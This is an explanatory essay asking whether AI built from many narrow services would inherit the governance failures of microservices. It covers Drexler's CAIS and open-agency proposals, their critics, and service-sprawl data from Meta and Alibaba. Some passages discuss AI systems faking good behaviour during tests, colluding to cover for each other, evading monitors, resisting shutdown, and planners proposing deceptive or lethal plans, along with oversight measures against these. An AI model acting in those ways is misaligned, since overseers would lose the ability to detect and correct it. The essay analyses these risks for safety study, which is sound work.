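# Would building AI from many narrow services inherit the governance failures of software architecture?

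## What do "AI services" and "microservices" mean?

A microservice is a program with a narrow function that its developers release separately and that other programs call over a network. Large websites often run on hundreds of them. An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, such as translating a document, using bounded resources and time. Both ideas come from the way software engineers divide large systems into parts that a person can understand one at a time. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI take the form of many AI services instead of one general agent, and pointed to software engineering as a model. But some companies that had divided their software into microservices found that the services multiplied, came to depend on one another and lost clear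 owners. Whether AI services would develop the same problems depends on how much they have in common with microservices.

### One order, two ways of building the shop

In the simplest design, an online shop is a monolith, a program that its developers build and release as one unit. When a customer orders a kettle, the program finds it in its database, reserves it, records the payment and books a courier. These steps are parts of the same program, so they don't have to send each other messages over a network. The database can also treat the order as a transaction, meaning that either all the records change or none do. If the courier booking fails, the database cancels the reservation too.

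This design causes more problems as the shop grows. A developer who changes a few lines of the delivery code has to rebuild and release the entire program, a problem Lewis and Fowler (2014) pointed out in *Microservices*, an early and much-cited description of the newer style. When a sale brings crowds to the product pages, the shop has to run more copies of the whole program, including the delivery code.

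Now suppose the shop's developers rebuild it as services. A service is a part of a system that performs a defined task for a client, which may be a person or another program. An order program sends the stock service a product number and a quantity, and gets back a reservation or a refusal. It then sends the amount and card details to the payment service, and the address to the delivery service. Each service runs as a separate program with its own database, which the other services cannot open.

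An interface is an agreement about how one part may call another and what it will get back. As long as the payment service accepts the same messages and returns the same replies, its developers can rewrite everything behind the interface without telling the rest of the shop. Coupling is the degree to which changing or breaking one part affects another. Stock and delivery are loosely coupled if the stock developers can change how they count kettles without affecting deliveries. They are tightly coupled if the delivery service calculates postage from a weight that the stock service supplies, because a switch from grams to kilograms would make the delivery service treat every parcel as a thousand times too light. Engineers call a system a distributed monolith when its services are so tightly coupled that developers must change or release them together.

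Splitting the shop into services also breaks up the transaction. Suppose the payment goes through and the delivery service then rejects the address. Nothing undoes the payment unless a developer has written a step that refunds it. Lewis and Fowler write that transactions across several services are notoriously hard to build, so teams using microservices normally tolerate some inconsistency and repair it afterwards. They think this is worthwhile as long as the mistakes cost less than the business a company would lose by insisting on more consistency. The trade-off can differ from step to step. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, said in ACM Queue that taking an order, checking an item's availability and creating a shipment each need a different approach.

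An interaction failure occurs when each service works as specified but their combination does not. For example, the order program might be set to resend a payment request if it gets no reply within five seconds. If the payment service charges the card but replies late, the order program sends a second request, and the payment service charges the card again.

To find such a fault, an engineer needs a trace, a record of the path one request took through several services. One common method is to attach the same identifying number to every message the order sets off. The trace is short with three services, but opening Amazon's front page set off calls to more than 100, as Vogels told the computer scientist Jim Gray in *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (2006). In *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures*, Nuthalapati (2026) judges that following one request through dozens of services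 is substantially harder than tracking down an equivalent fault in a monolith, because the number of possible paths grows much faster than the number of services.

Each service should also have an owner, the person or team responsible for maintaining it and accountable for what it does. Amazon assigned each service to a single team, which designed, built and ran it. In the kettle shop, the payment team would fix the payment service when it crashes, but it would still be unclear who should fix the double charge, because the order team and the payment team can each show that their own program did what it should.

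### From shared services to microservices

Amazon began as a monolith. By 2001, Vogels told Gray, the program that served its web pages could no longer grow. Some parts needed to expand separately but shared resources with code their developers did not know, and there was "no clear ownership". The company moved to services before the approach had a popular name.

Service-oriented architecture became the fashionable name for building business software from larger shared services, a practice common in the 2000s. For instance, a bank's branches, call centre and mortgage arm might all use one customer-records service. *Microservice Transition and its Granularity Problem* (2019), a review of the research literature, lists complexity, duplicated code and inconsistent interfaces as the problems this style was meant to solve. *Reference Model for Service Oriented Architecture 1.0* (2006), from the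 industry standards body OASIS, gives the aims as reuse, growth and interoperability, and allows for services "under the control of different ownership domains". Many companies connected their services through an enterprise service bus, central software that could route and translate messages and apply business rules to them on the way.

The microservices style keeps the services but removes the bus. A group of software architects discussed the word "microservices" at a workshop near Venice in May 2011 and settled on it a year later. In the style that Lewis and Fowler describe, each service is small and covers one area of the business, and the connections between services do little more than carry messages. There is a bare minimum of central management, and each team chooses its own programming language and database. The teams are also responsible for applying rules to messages, which a company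 could previously do in one place, on the bus.

In *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners*, Nogueira, Felizardo and colleagues (2024) asked 53 software practitioners who use microservices what their organisations wanted from the change. The most common answer was easier maintenance (81%), followed by scaling (79%) and independent, automated release (75%). About half chose team autonomy. Reliability could also be a reason. Nuthalapati recounts that Netflix began its move in 2008 after a corrupted database stopped its DVD shipments for about three days.

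The reasons in the survey do not include oversight of the system's behaviour. That alone is weak evidence, because respondents mostly chose from a prepared list, and 77% of them worked in Brazil. They could add their own reasons, but the three they added concerned cloud resources, operational autonomy and how to draw service boundaries. *From Monolithic Systems to Microservices* (2019) is based on interviews in which practitioners gave reasons in their own words. It sorts 97 reasons into 22 motivations, and the leading ones are also practical: maintainability, ease of release and team organisation.

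Some adopters of services did care about control. Easier maintenance includes easier correction of faults. Vogels counted ownership among the main gains at Amazon, and Uber's *Service-Oriented Architecture* (2015) names "clear ownership" as a goal of breaking up the ride-hailing company's monolith. But these are gains in control over one service at a time. The design tends to reduce control over the system as a whole, because it deliberately hides the inside of each part. OASIS calls it a cornerstone of service-oriented architecture that people can use a capability without knowing all its details. This is very convenient for a programmer who wants to take a payment, but an investigator who wants to know why the customer paid twice needs those details.

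### AI services, general agents and compound systems

Drexler uses "services" for tasks that a system performs for a client, which may itself be a program. The usual short definition of an AI service in his sense, given on the forum LessWrong, is that it delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. A general agent is a single AI system that pursues varied or open-ended tasks itself. In the kettle shop, an AI service might draft replies to complaints, while a general agent might be told to run the shop at a profit and decide for itself to renegotiate with the courier.

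Many systems fall in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a scale, from agents that specialise in particular tasks to agents that can shift between domains. The word "agent" doesn't mark the boundary either, because in Drexler's scheme an agent can be a service as long as its task has limits.

A compound AI system is a product that combines several model calls, models, tools or agents. The term describes how developers build a product, whereas "AI service" and "general agent" describe the job it does. A general agent may therefore also be a compound system, with a language model that calls a search engine and a calculator. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) shortens "compound AI systems" to CAIS, which is also Drexler's abbreviation for "comprehensive AI services".

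Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, give compound systems a mathematical form that makes the comparison with the shop more exact. They write a system as Φ = (G, F). G is a graph, a set of points with arrows between them, in which each point is a component and each arrow shows where its output can go. F is the set of operations, one for each component, such as a call to a language model or a search through documents. Component *i* turns its input into an output by the rule

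Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the input, Yᵢ the output and Θᵢ the component's settings. The settings include numbers, such as the weights of a model, and also text, such as the prompt that tells the model what to do. The arrow from component *i* to component *j* is active only when a condition cᵢⱼ(τ) equals 1, where τ stands for the state of the work so far.

The route through the system can therefore change with every question and with what the components produce along the way. An ordinary shop's software also branches, for example by ending an order when a card is refused, but the developers wrote that rule and anyone can look it up. In a compound AI system, the path may depend on a paragraph generated by a language model, so a diagram of the components is less useful to an investigator trying to establish what happened in a given case, and the trace matters more.

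Several components may also share a base model, the trained general model on which developers build them. For example, one component might summarise complaints and another might approve refunds, using the same model with different prompts. Their separate interfaces make them two services, but a weakness in the model would be present in both.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

Proposals for AI services usually call the services narrow, which can mean at least three things. A narrow task is a limited job, such as answering only refund requests. Narrow permissions limit what a system may read or do, whatever its job is. The refund assistant might be allowed to pay out up to £50 and to open only the order under discussion. A system with narrow ability could do little beyond its task even if someone asked it to and gave it access.

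A service is often narrow in one of task, ability and permissions but broad in another. Drexler's favourite example, machine translation, has a narrow task but potentially very wide ability. A translator only turns text into text, yet to do this well for any document it would need to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives. Drexler argues that such a system can still be safe, because developers can train it to apply all that knowledge to translation alone. A chess program that runs with an administrator's password has narrow ability but broad permissions.

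These kinds of narrowness also depend on different safeguards. Permissions are enforced outside the component, so the payment service can refuse a £500 refund whatever the assistant sends. Drexler relies partly on this, arguing that limits on resources and information at a component's boundary constrain its capabilities. Keeping a component to a narrow task depends on its training or instructions working as the developers intended. Ability is a property of the model itself, and a short prompt about refunds does not remove what a large base model has learned about other subjects.

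An ordinary payment service is narrow in ability almost by default, because it contains only the procedures that programmers wrote into it. This also limits the ways it can malfunction. An AI service built on a general model may have an equally narrow task but be able to do far more, and this is the most obvious way the analogy between the two kinds of service could fail.

### What oversight and inheritance would require

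Oversight is the ability to see what a system does, to stop or correct it, and to hold someone answerable for it. The double charge shows why these three need separate treatment. To see the fault, somebody at the shop must notice the second payment and be able to work out how it happened. To correct it, somebody must be able to stop the repeated charges, preferably without closing the shop, and change the programs so that it doesn't happen again. For someone to be answerable, a particular person or team must be responsible for explaining the fault, refunding the customer and getting the programs fixed.

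A company can have any of these without the others. It may store perfect traces that nobody reads. It may be able to switch off the payment service at once but have no way to know when it should. It may list an owner for every service but have nobody responsible for what happens between two of them. Dividing a system can therefore improve oversight in one respect and damage it in another, so anyone who claims that division "helps oversight" needs to specify which respect they mean.

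The claim that AI services would inherit a failure of software services is stronger than the claim that the two are similar. First, the cause of the software failure must also operate in AI. If software services lost their owners because companies reorganised their teams while the programs kept running, then AI components must also be liable to keep running after their teams are gone. Second, the cause must operate at a comparable scale. A company needs a directory when it runs a thousand services but not when it runs three, so evidence from the large company has little bearing on an AI product with five components. Third, the known repairs must not carry over to AI. Engineers have had years to develop traces, interface checks and registers of owners, and if these work as well for AI components, the builders of AI services would face work that engineers already know how to do.

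If AI services don't share the cause of the failures in software, the analogy is mistaken. If they share the cause but not the scale, the software record is a warning about what could happen as AI systems grow. AI services may also fail in ways that payment services never did, which would be a reason not to divide AI, but not a failure inherited from software. If a single general agent would suffer just as badly from a failure, that failure is no reason to prefer the agent.

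## Why might dividing AI into services make it easier to oversee?

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* to challenge a view of advanced AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had popularized. In this view, a single agent learns to improve its own abilities, gains an enormous lead over everyone else and uses it to pursue whatever goal it has. Many open-ended goals would give the agent a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, so its developers might have only one chance to get the goal right.

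The report starts instead from how people develop AI now. Researchers pick a task, collect data, train a model, test it and release it. AI systems could take over each of these steps, and progress could then become very fast without any single system rewriting itself. In this scheme, general intelligence is the ability to produce new services on demand. If the kettle shop starts getting letters in Welsh, it can order a translator from a service that builds translators, so it doesn't need an assistant that can learn Welsh on the job. The services are "comprehensive" because together they could do anything a general agent could do, including building a general agent.

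The translator does not have to keep learning once the shop starts using it. Drexler separates learning from competence, and notes that each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software. This makes oversight easier because the version the shop tested in March is the same one that answers letters in April. Self-driving cars show how errors could be corrected. The maker pools experience from the whole fleet, trains an improved version centrally and tests it before release. With N cars on the road and a prompt fix for each new error, any one car's chance of meeting a given error is at most 1/N. That bound assumes the fix arrives before other cars meet the same conditions, so it fails if a snowstorm triggers the same fault across the whole fleet in one morning.

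In Section 3.7 of the report, Drexler appeals directly to software engineering, writing that dividing large functions into smaller ones has been "essential to making systems comprehensible, implementable, and maintainable". He names two principles, modularity (dividing up what a system does) and abstraction (separating what a part does from how it does it), and predicts that both will still work for superintelligent services. The section is two paragraphs long and cites no particular system. The argument draws on real engineering experience, but programmers had written every step of every part in the systems that engineers made comprehensible.

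Another difference is that Amazon cut up an existing monolith, whereas Drexler expects AI developers to join separate components, such as one for vision and one for planning. He warns against thinking of the result as a single intelligence that somebody has partitioned. AI developers may therefore avoid the problems of cutting up a working program, but they could still face the problems of running many connected parts.

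### From tested parts to an overseen whole

The report doesn't set out the case for oversight as one argument, but several of its sections together supply the premises:

1. People can test each part separately.
2. The boundaries between parts hold, so that each part gets only the information and resources its designers meant it to have.
3. Parts that pass their tests combine into a sound whole.
4. Parts that are independent of one another can check each other's work.
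5. People can see what the whole system is doing and redirect it.

If all five premises are true, people could oversee a system of AI services better than they could oversee an equally capable general agent. The premises address two of the three components of oversight, seeing and correcting, but not the third, which is who would be accountable for the result.

**Separate testing** is ordinary software practice, but Drexler also gives a reason for it that is specific to AI. An agent with its own goals might behave well during a test so that its developers release it. Testers have less reason to suspect this of a component that only predicts which actions people would approve of, and they can try it in several settings. Testing is harder when a service has no precise specification. A tester can check whether a stock service returned a reservation or a refusal, as it must, but nobody has written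 a formal specification of good translation. Drexler thinks translators can be built without one, because the training data and the measure of success define the task well enough. Even so, testers can only sample a translator's behaviour and hope that the sample is representative.

The software analogy depends mostly on boundaries. The report lists several ways to constrain a component without understanding how it works inside. Developers can limit the information that reaches it, restart it from a saved state so that it remembers nothing of its last job, or train it on a narrow set of tasks. They can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which limits how much of the larger model's knowledge carries over.

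These constraints resemble the payment service's closed database, but AI components built on language models are also coupled through shared text. In modular software, the logic of a part is in its code. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, observe that an AI agent's effective program depends on the text it is given at each step, which the system assembles from global files such as prompts, plans and descriptions of skills. Someone who edits a plan that five agents read may change the behaviour of all five without changing any interface. The boundary can still stop an agent from opening the bank account, but it is much worse at keeping the agent's behaviour the same from one week to the next.

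Drexler concedes most about what happens when services are combined. He argues that a structured system allows people to test both the components and the whole, which is a weaker claim than that good components make a good whole. In Section 6.9 of his report, he predicts that unintended, perverse interactions among some sets of services "will likely be a routine occurrence". In Section 14.8, he warns that coupled services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He calls for designers to study how to make such systems stable and transparent, and for researchers who study agents to work out what the unwanted behaviour might look like.

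The report's defence against this danger draws partly on decision theory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Drexler grants that this may describe an individual service, but a group of such services need not maximise anything. Different agents' utilities have no standard method of addition, and game theory shows that rational agents who interact can reach an outcome that all of them consider worse than another possible one.

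This is a good reply to the fear that many services will automatically merge into one large adversary. But the result that reassures Drexler also explains why failures caused by interactions between services are hard to prevent by design. Suppose two services share a server, and each gets its answers sooner if it sends every request twice. If both do so, the server has double the work and both wait longer than if neither had. Each service did what was best for its own task, and no hidden agent planned the slowdown.

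He hopes such failures will happen early and often, so that researchers learn from many small ones instead of facing a dangerous agent unprepared. That is reasonable if the frequent failures resemble the rare, serious ones. But experience with duplicate requests, for example, might teach engineers very little about services that jointly begin to evade their monitors. The experiments discussed later, on whether tested AI components combine safely, are better evidence than the analogy to software.

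**Independent checks** are common in engineering, where teams seek rival proposals, outside reviews and deliberate attacks on their own designs. Drexler considers a hard case, in which developers want answers from superintelligent systems that may be trying to deceive them. In response to the common objection that the systems would cover for one another, he argues that developers can make collusion harder. Collusion is easiest, he says, when there are few participants, a partial conspiracy is enough, the participants have similar histories and goals, they deal with each other repeatedly in full view, and everyone knows that these conditions hold. Developers can instead use many systems with different training and opposed objectives, erase their memories between problems, and tell each one only what its task requires, so that a single honest critic can expose a plot.

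Extra critics help much less when they share blind spots. Suppose each critic misses 10% of bad proposals. If three critics miss them independently, the chance that all three miss a given bad proposal is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss at least 5% of bad proposals, and adding a hundred more critics with the same blind spot won't lower that minimum.

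A shared base model is an obvious source of common blind spots. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, faults the 2019 report for neglecting this subject. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a forum comment, points out that all copies of ChatGPT receive the same upgrades and so learn the same news about the world. Different prompts and extra training can make copies differ, but somebody has to measure whether they make different mistakes. Software offers little guidance on this, because a payment service and a delivery service built by different teams seldom share anything comparable to a base model's training.

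Human direction depends on people being able to see how the services connect. Rohin Shah, a computer scientist who summarised Drexler's report on LessWrong, suggests that a monitor could look at which other services a component calls. A translation service that started calling the payment service would stand out. People also have more places to intervene, because they can put a question to one service or to its competitor, a choice they don't have with a single agent. Drexler also argues that people can guide and monitor fast AI research without taking part in every step.

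Software is only a partial precedent here too, because someone overseeing the whole system may need the details that abstraction lets most engineers ignore.

### Proposers, critics and implementers

The 2019 report did not account for large language models, and readers could easily take it to mean that developers would train a separate model for each job. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* uses invented figures to explain why that would be wasteful. Suppose automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. If a general model instead costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task is as expensive as before but every later one costs a thousandth as much. Specialisation would then survive mainly because small, specialised models are cheaper to run.

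A single language model can now translate, summarise, converse and write code. This removes some of the safety that readers might have hoped to get from keeping each system's abilities narrow. It also weakens the report's argument that putting every ability into one general agent would be needlessly complicated.

In 2023 Drexler proposed an "open agency" model that starts from such systems. It divides a large task into roles. Generative models propose plans, other models criticise them, and people use the criticisms to choose a plan. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget. Other systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan in response.

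Suppose the kettle shop wants fewer late deliveries. Under the open agency model, its manager would put that goal in a prompt, get back ten plans and reject most of them. One critic might estimate the cost of each plan, another might look for breaches of employment law, and a third might look for ways drivers could game a new bonus. The manager then picks a plan to try in one town for a month. One agent rewrites the delivery schedule and another emails customers, and neither has authority to do anything else. A general agent with the same goal could do all this by itself, and the manager might not find out about the new bonus until the drivers mentioned it.

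Drexler's open agency separates roles, not abilities. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so the same very capable model could fill every role. This keeps the scheme relevant now that general models do so many jobs, but a component's safety has to come from the prompt it receives, what it is allowed to do, and who checks its output. In the 2019 report, a component might instead be safe because it was unable to do anything else.

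Dividing AI into services helps oversight most because the system that makes a plan must pass it to other components. A general agent's plan might exist only as patterns of numbers inside a neural network. An open agency's plan must be clear enough for other components to act on, and Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. He says, "with caveats", that people could read the plans too. The caveats matter because a readable plan can still omit why the planning system selected it, or be too long for anyone to check before the deadline.

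Open agencies suit work that already needs several skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler accepts a single agent for driving or board games, where the task is narrow and decisions come quickly. For the longer work, he says that merging planning, management, performance and auditing into one opaque process would be a disadvantage. Organisations already separate these roles, partly so that they can hold somebody to account. The essay mentions accountability mechanisms for the agents that carry out a plan, but it doesn't settle who would be accountable if a good plan, a fair critic and a careful implementer together produced a disaster.

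### Can the parts be both useful and safe?

The main objection, as Ngo (2019) put it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that developers will struggle to make a very powerful service safe even by itself, and will struggle to combine weak ones into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

The second half rests on the claim that many hard tasks can't be divided neatly. While writing the essay, Ngo had to keep in mind and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, while drawing on a wide range of other knowledge. It is hard to say which service would hold that impression, or what it would send to the writing service. A system could have modules, but Ngo doubts that people could understand all of them and their connections without giving up a great deal of performance, because learned structures often work better than the ones people design. If the parts need not perform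 tasks that people understand, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and building a system from services would no longer be a reason to think it safe.

Drexler argues that broad competence contains many distinct tasks, and that components trained in depth often do better than one system trained on everything at once. For example, a driving system may rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but a component that has learned how children behave in playgrounds will be ready for it. The example is persuasive about performance but weaker as a defence of oversight, because Drexler adds that components can be distinct yet deeply integrated in their internal representations. Two components may work well together by exchanging long lists of numbers that a human observer can't interpret.

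Somebody or something must also combine the modules. Ngo worries about an "overseer" service that selects and combines others to perform arbitrary tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow complex plans over long periods, so it would closely resemble the general agent that the design was meant to avoid. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, and concludes that the real disagreement is about how well such a divided overseer would compete. That seems right, and experiments can address this question, which can't be settled by defining what a service is.

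Pressure to save time could also lead companies to remove people. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive between two AI systems if the executive can no longer improve on the advice of one or the work of the other. Ngo fears that the remaining systems would merge into one with a goal such as maximising shareholder value, and reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. Ngo and Drexler disagree less than the dilemma suggests, because Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, and mainly doubts that the world would stop at services.

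In 2022 Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a blunter version of the dilemma in an imaginary conversation with Drexler. Either the separate services lack what is essential to intelligence and achieve nothing important, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Soares warns that the imaginary Drexler may be a caricature, and in one respect he is, because the real Drexler's argument about collusion assumes superintelligent components from the start, and the open agency model lets developers make any component as capable as they like. Drexler can accept that one component might contain the whole alignment problem and still argue that the surrounding roles, budgets and critics make a failure less damaging.

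Soares expects a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. Tests done before that point would then be a poor guide to how the system behaves afterwards. A fixed release offers some protection, because the model is no longer being trained and cannot gain abilities that way. But Soares thinks an AI system could also gain abilities by other routes, much as humans get many of theirs from culture and textbooks instead of genes. In the discussion of Drexler's report, Shah makes the related point that a trained system with access to an external memory might carry out planning that its training procedure never performed. Developers who want the benefit of a fixed release therefore have to control the system's external memory as well as the model.

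The researcher Wei Dai raised a more practical problem in the same discussion of Drexler's report. Someone could connect existing services into a general agent. Dai also asked why a planning service should be safe merely because it works within limits. If asked for a way to cure cancer, it might produce a plan that involves deceiving or killing people, and deliver it well before its deadline. Shah replied that people could at least find the dangerous steps more easily in a plan than inside an agent. Dai had already pointed out that a developer in a hurry could remove whatever makes plans readable to people and have the planner write directly for other machines.

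The design's safety comes from the review between planning and action, because limits on time and resources restrict how long the planner works but not what its plan would do to the world. Drexler accepts that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe general agents, and he thinks people will probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it.

Ngo complains that the word "service" replaces one fuzzy notion, artificial general intelligence, with another. If a task is any result that a client wants, then "make this company as rich as possible" is a task, and a system that pursues it without limit provides a service. A more exact approach describes the services as a network, like the graph that Lee and colleagues use for compound systems, and gives each service a measure of error that its training reduces. People can provide some of the services, such as approving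 refunds. Researchers can then ask how an error in one service spreads to the next, when several services fail together, and under what conditions the network starts to behave like an agent. The network description does not answer these questions by itself, but it lets researchers study measurable properties instead of arguing about what counts as a service.

If the "box inversion" hypothesis is right, dividing AI into services may not remove problems at all. In the older picture, developers try to keep a powerful AI inside a box. In a world full of AI services, the powerful systems are everywhere outside, and people need something like a box to protect themselves. The hypothesis is that most problems in one picture have a counterpart in the other. For instance, an imperfect training process might produce an AI with an unwanted goal. The counterpart is competition that pushes many actors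 toward a result nobody chose, as when scientists spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with each other but win no more money overall. Similarly, the problem of keeping one AI correctable becomes the problem of building security services strong enough to protect people but restrained enough not to rule them.

The correspondence is an intuition, not formally proven, and a problem's counterpart may be much easier or much harder than the original. Economists and regulators have long experience with harmful competition, while nobody has comparable experience correcting a superintelligence. But if the correspondence holds even roughly, an overseer of AI services should spend less effort on the inner workings of each service and more on how the services affect one another.

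### Earlier uses of the software comparison

The idea behind AI services has roots in computing older than microservices. The economist Robin Hanson traces it to 1988 work in which Drexler and Mark Miller imagined computer systems finely divided into modules, each with its own resources and property rights. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, also comes close to comparing AI services with software architecture, though for a different purpose. He thinks many people who worry about AI risk treat the history of software and business as irrelevant and repeat a beginner's mistake of "overestimating the ease of making large unstructured software systems".

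Hanson notes that Drexler and his critics seem to agree that people can see and control interfaces more easily than the insides of services. Hanson thinks they disagree about how large the natural "lumps" are. Economists ask a similar question about companies, which tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination or a supplier contract would be hard to write, and to buy them otherwise. By analogy, developers would keep two AI tasks in one system when the tasks need constant adjustment to each other. The most efficient boundaries between systems might then be quite different from the ones that would suit an overseer.

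McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review that Hanson quotes, was only partly convinced. McCluskey argues that the situation is so new that readers should distrust an extrapolation from standard software practice, but also shouldn't put much confidence in any alternative. Modularity normally makes software easier to develop but seems to matter less for machine learning. McCluskey adds that if people must approve each part of a project to cure cancer, the cure might come hours or months later than it would from a general agent.

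Hanson and McCluskey both ask whether the benefits of dividing software carry over to AI. *Arbiter* (2026), a paper on conflicts inside system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give an AI agent), addresses the costs more directly. It says that monoliths gather contradictions where their subsystems meet, as different teams add features independently, while microservices fail when two services hold inconsistent versions of the agreement between them. According to *Arbiter*, system prompts show the same patterns "for the same structural reasons". For example, one team might tell an agent to answer every customer fully while another tells it to keep all replies under fifty words, and each instruction would pass its own team's review.

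## Can a company keep track of thousands of software services?

Before anyone can check how a company's services work together, they need to know which services exist. That is easy in the kettle shop, which has three. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had 18,500 in December 2022, according to *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023). The total depends partly on how Meta names its programs, but teams also have much more reason to create services than to remove them.

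### Why services multiply

Building a new service is often the quickest way for a team to add a feature. Suppose the kettle shop's marketing team wants to offer gift wrapping. It could ask the delivery team to add this to the delivery service and wait until that team has time, or it could build a small gift-wrap service itself and release it the same week. Microservices exist largely to make the second option possible. At Meta, each team has complete control over how it builds and maintains its services, and Huye and colleagues write that the system "evolves organically with no central coordination". A team that can set up an AI agent in an afternoon has the same incentive to add one rather than wait for another team.

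Experiments add to the total. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains how Instagram came to run more than 1,000 machine-learning models. Instagram ranks posts, comments, notifications and suggestions of people to tag. For each of these, some models find candidates, others make a rough selection, and others rank what remains. Engineers constantly test variants at every stage. If there were 20 things to rank, three stages for each and five variants at each stage, Instagram would need 300 models, even if nobody had decided to have that many. At the start of 2023, Instagram had only about ten models running on graphics processors, according to the announcement of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference series.

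Retiring a service is harder, because somebody first has to find out who still uses it. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14 days of records from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, covering about 65,000 microservices. Of these, 21% received fewer than ten calls. Some may have been useless, while others may have done a job that the company needs only at the end of each quarter, and the number of calls isn't enough to tell them apart. One busier service ranked 26th by the number of different services that called it over the whole period, but only 4,809th by the average number that called it each minute. An engineer who watched it for an hour would probably have missed most of the services that depended on it.

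The marketing team therefore has little to gain from switching off its gift-wrap service. It would save a little money each month but might break something for a team it has never met.

All teams share the burden of having many models. Instagram's teams used to share computing capacity first-come, first-served, so a team that ran many experiments left less for the others. Teams could also declare their own models highly important, which created more work for every team that supported those models. Each decision could make sense for the team that made it, even if the company would have been better off with fewer models.

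The number of services can also fall. Winchester and colleagues could follow the running copies of roughly 28,000 Alibaba services, and among these they counted 64 new services and 157 retirements in two weeks. They suggest that Alibaba may have been removing services it no longer needed, but two weeks is too short to establish a trend.

### Registries and review boards

Companies that adopted service-oriented architecture in the 2000s already knew they needed some control over their services. One method was a registry, a list where developers can look up which services exist and how to call them. A standard called UDDI extended this idea to the whole web, with public registries where any company could list its services. Cover Pages, an online reference work on markup languages, records a December 2005 notice that the main public registry was shutting down. Private registries, which the standard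 also covered, are easier to make work because an employer can require its teams to use them, so the shutdown doesn't show that registries are a bad idea.

Another method was to give a committee authority over services. Joachim, Beimborn and Weitzel (2013), in *The influence of SOA governance mechanisms on IT flexibility and service reuse*, tested this and other methods with data from 81 organisations that used service-oriented architecture. They report that only one in five firms had achieved the benefits they expected, such as more flexible systems or more reuse of services. A team that can reuse an existing service has less reason to build another.

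Organisations with common standards, processes for managing services and better-trained staff reused more services. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, those that set up new decision-making boards specifically for services had less reuse and less flexibility, and the study concludes that firms did better when they relied on their existing IT committees. The direction of cause is uncertain, since companies whose services were most disorganised may have been the most likely to set up a new board. But a board can plausibly make things worse, because a team that must wait a month for permission to share a service may quietly build its own.

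*SOA what?*, Weitzel's short summary for the finance industry, points out that industry analysts blamed weak governance for the failures of service-oriented architecture. The survey supports a narrower version of that view. The kinds of governance that helped were mostly ones that made it easier for teams to do the right thing, such as standards and training, while adding another layer of approval did not help.

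### What the researchers counted at Meta

Microservices removed much of that central control, and Meta shows what can follow at a very large scale. Huye and colleagues studied Meta's logs of the services that ran each day from 1 March 2021 to 21 December 2022. On the last day, the 18,500 active services ran as more than 12 million instances, or running copies. The number of instances is a poor measure of how much there is to oversee, because copies of one service normally do the same job. The service that handles most requests from outside had 557,000 copies. The total number of instances almost doubled in 22 months, mainly because teams launched new services rather than more copies of old ones.

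Teams introduced 180,000 new service names during the period, or about 270 a day. By the end, 89.7% of these had been retired, meaning that their names never appeared in the logs again. The figure includes experiments that lasted a few days as well as services that a team deliberately replaced.

The study reports over 180,000 connections between services in its summary of findings but 393,622 in its detailed analysis, which counts a connection wherever one service called another at least once. Huye's doctoral dissertation, *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* (2026), repeats both numbers without reconciling them.

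The study's averages provide a partial check. Services that had any callers had 14 on average, so 18,500 services could have had about 260,000 connections at most. The larger count therefore probably covers more service names than were active that day, and the smaller count may leave out some kinds of service, but both explanations are guesses.

The network was sparse by either count. If each of 18,500 services could call every service, there would be about 342 million (18,500²) possible connections. The larger count is about one in 870 of these, and the smaller is about one in 1,900.

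This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the share of possible connections in use falls whenever a company adds services, even if none of them becomes any simpler. If *n* services each call *k* others on average, they use *nk* of *n*² possible connections, a share of *k/n*. Alibaba had three and a half times as many services as Meta and used about a ninth of Meta's share of the possible connections, but at both companies, a service that called others called about 12 on average.

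The team that runs one service may therefore have about as many other services to deal with in a huge system as in a large one. But someone responsible for the whole system has more connections to understand each time a service is added. A few services also have far more connections than the average. At Meta, one service that stores passwords and other credentials had 14,084 callers.

### One platform with thousands of names

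The Meta finding most relevant to AI services is that a single platform for hosting machine-learning models accounted for 60% of the services on an average day. Huye and colleagues learned this by asking Meta's engineers why so many services had names that began "inference_platform/model_type_" and ended in a random number. The platform hosts models for many users inside the company. Its engineers had given each user's model a separate service name so that Meta's scheduler, the software that assigns programs to machines, could release and scale each model independently.

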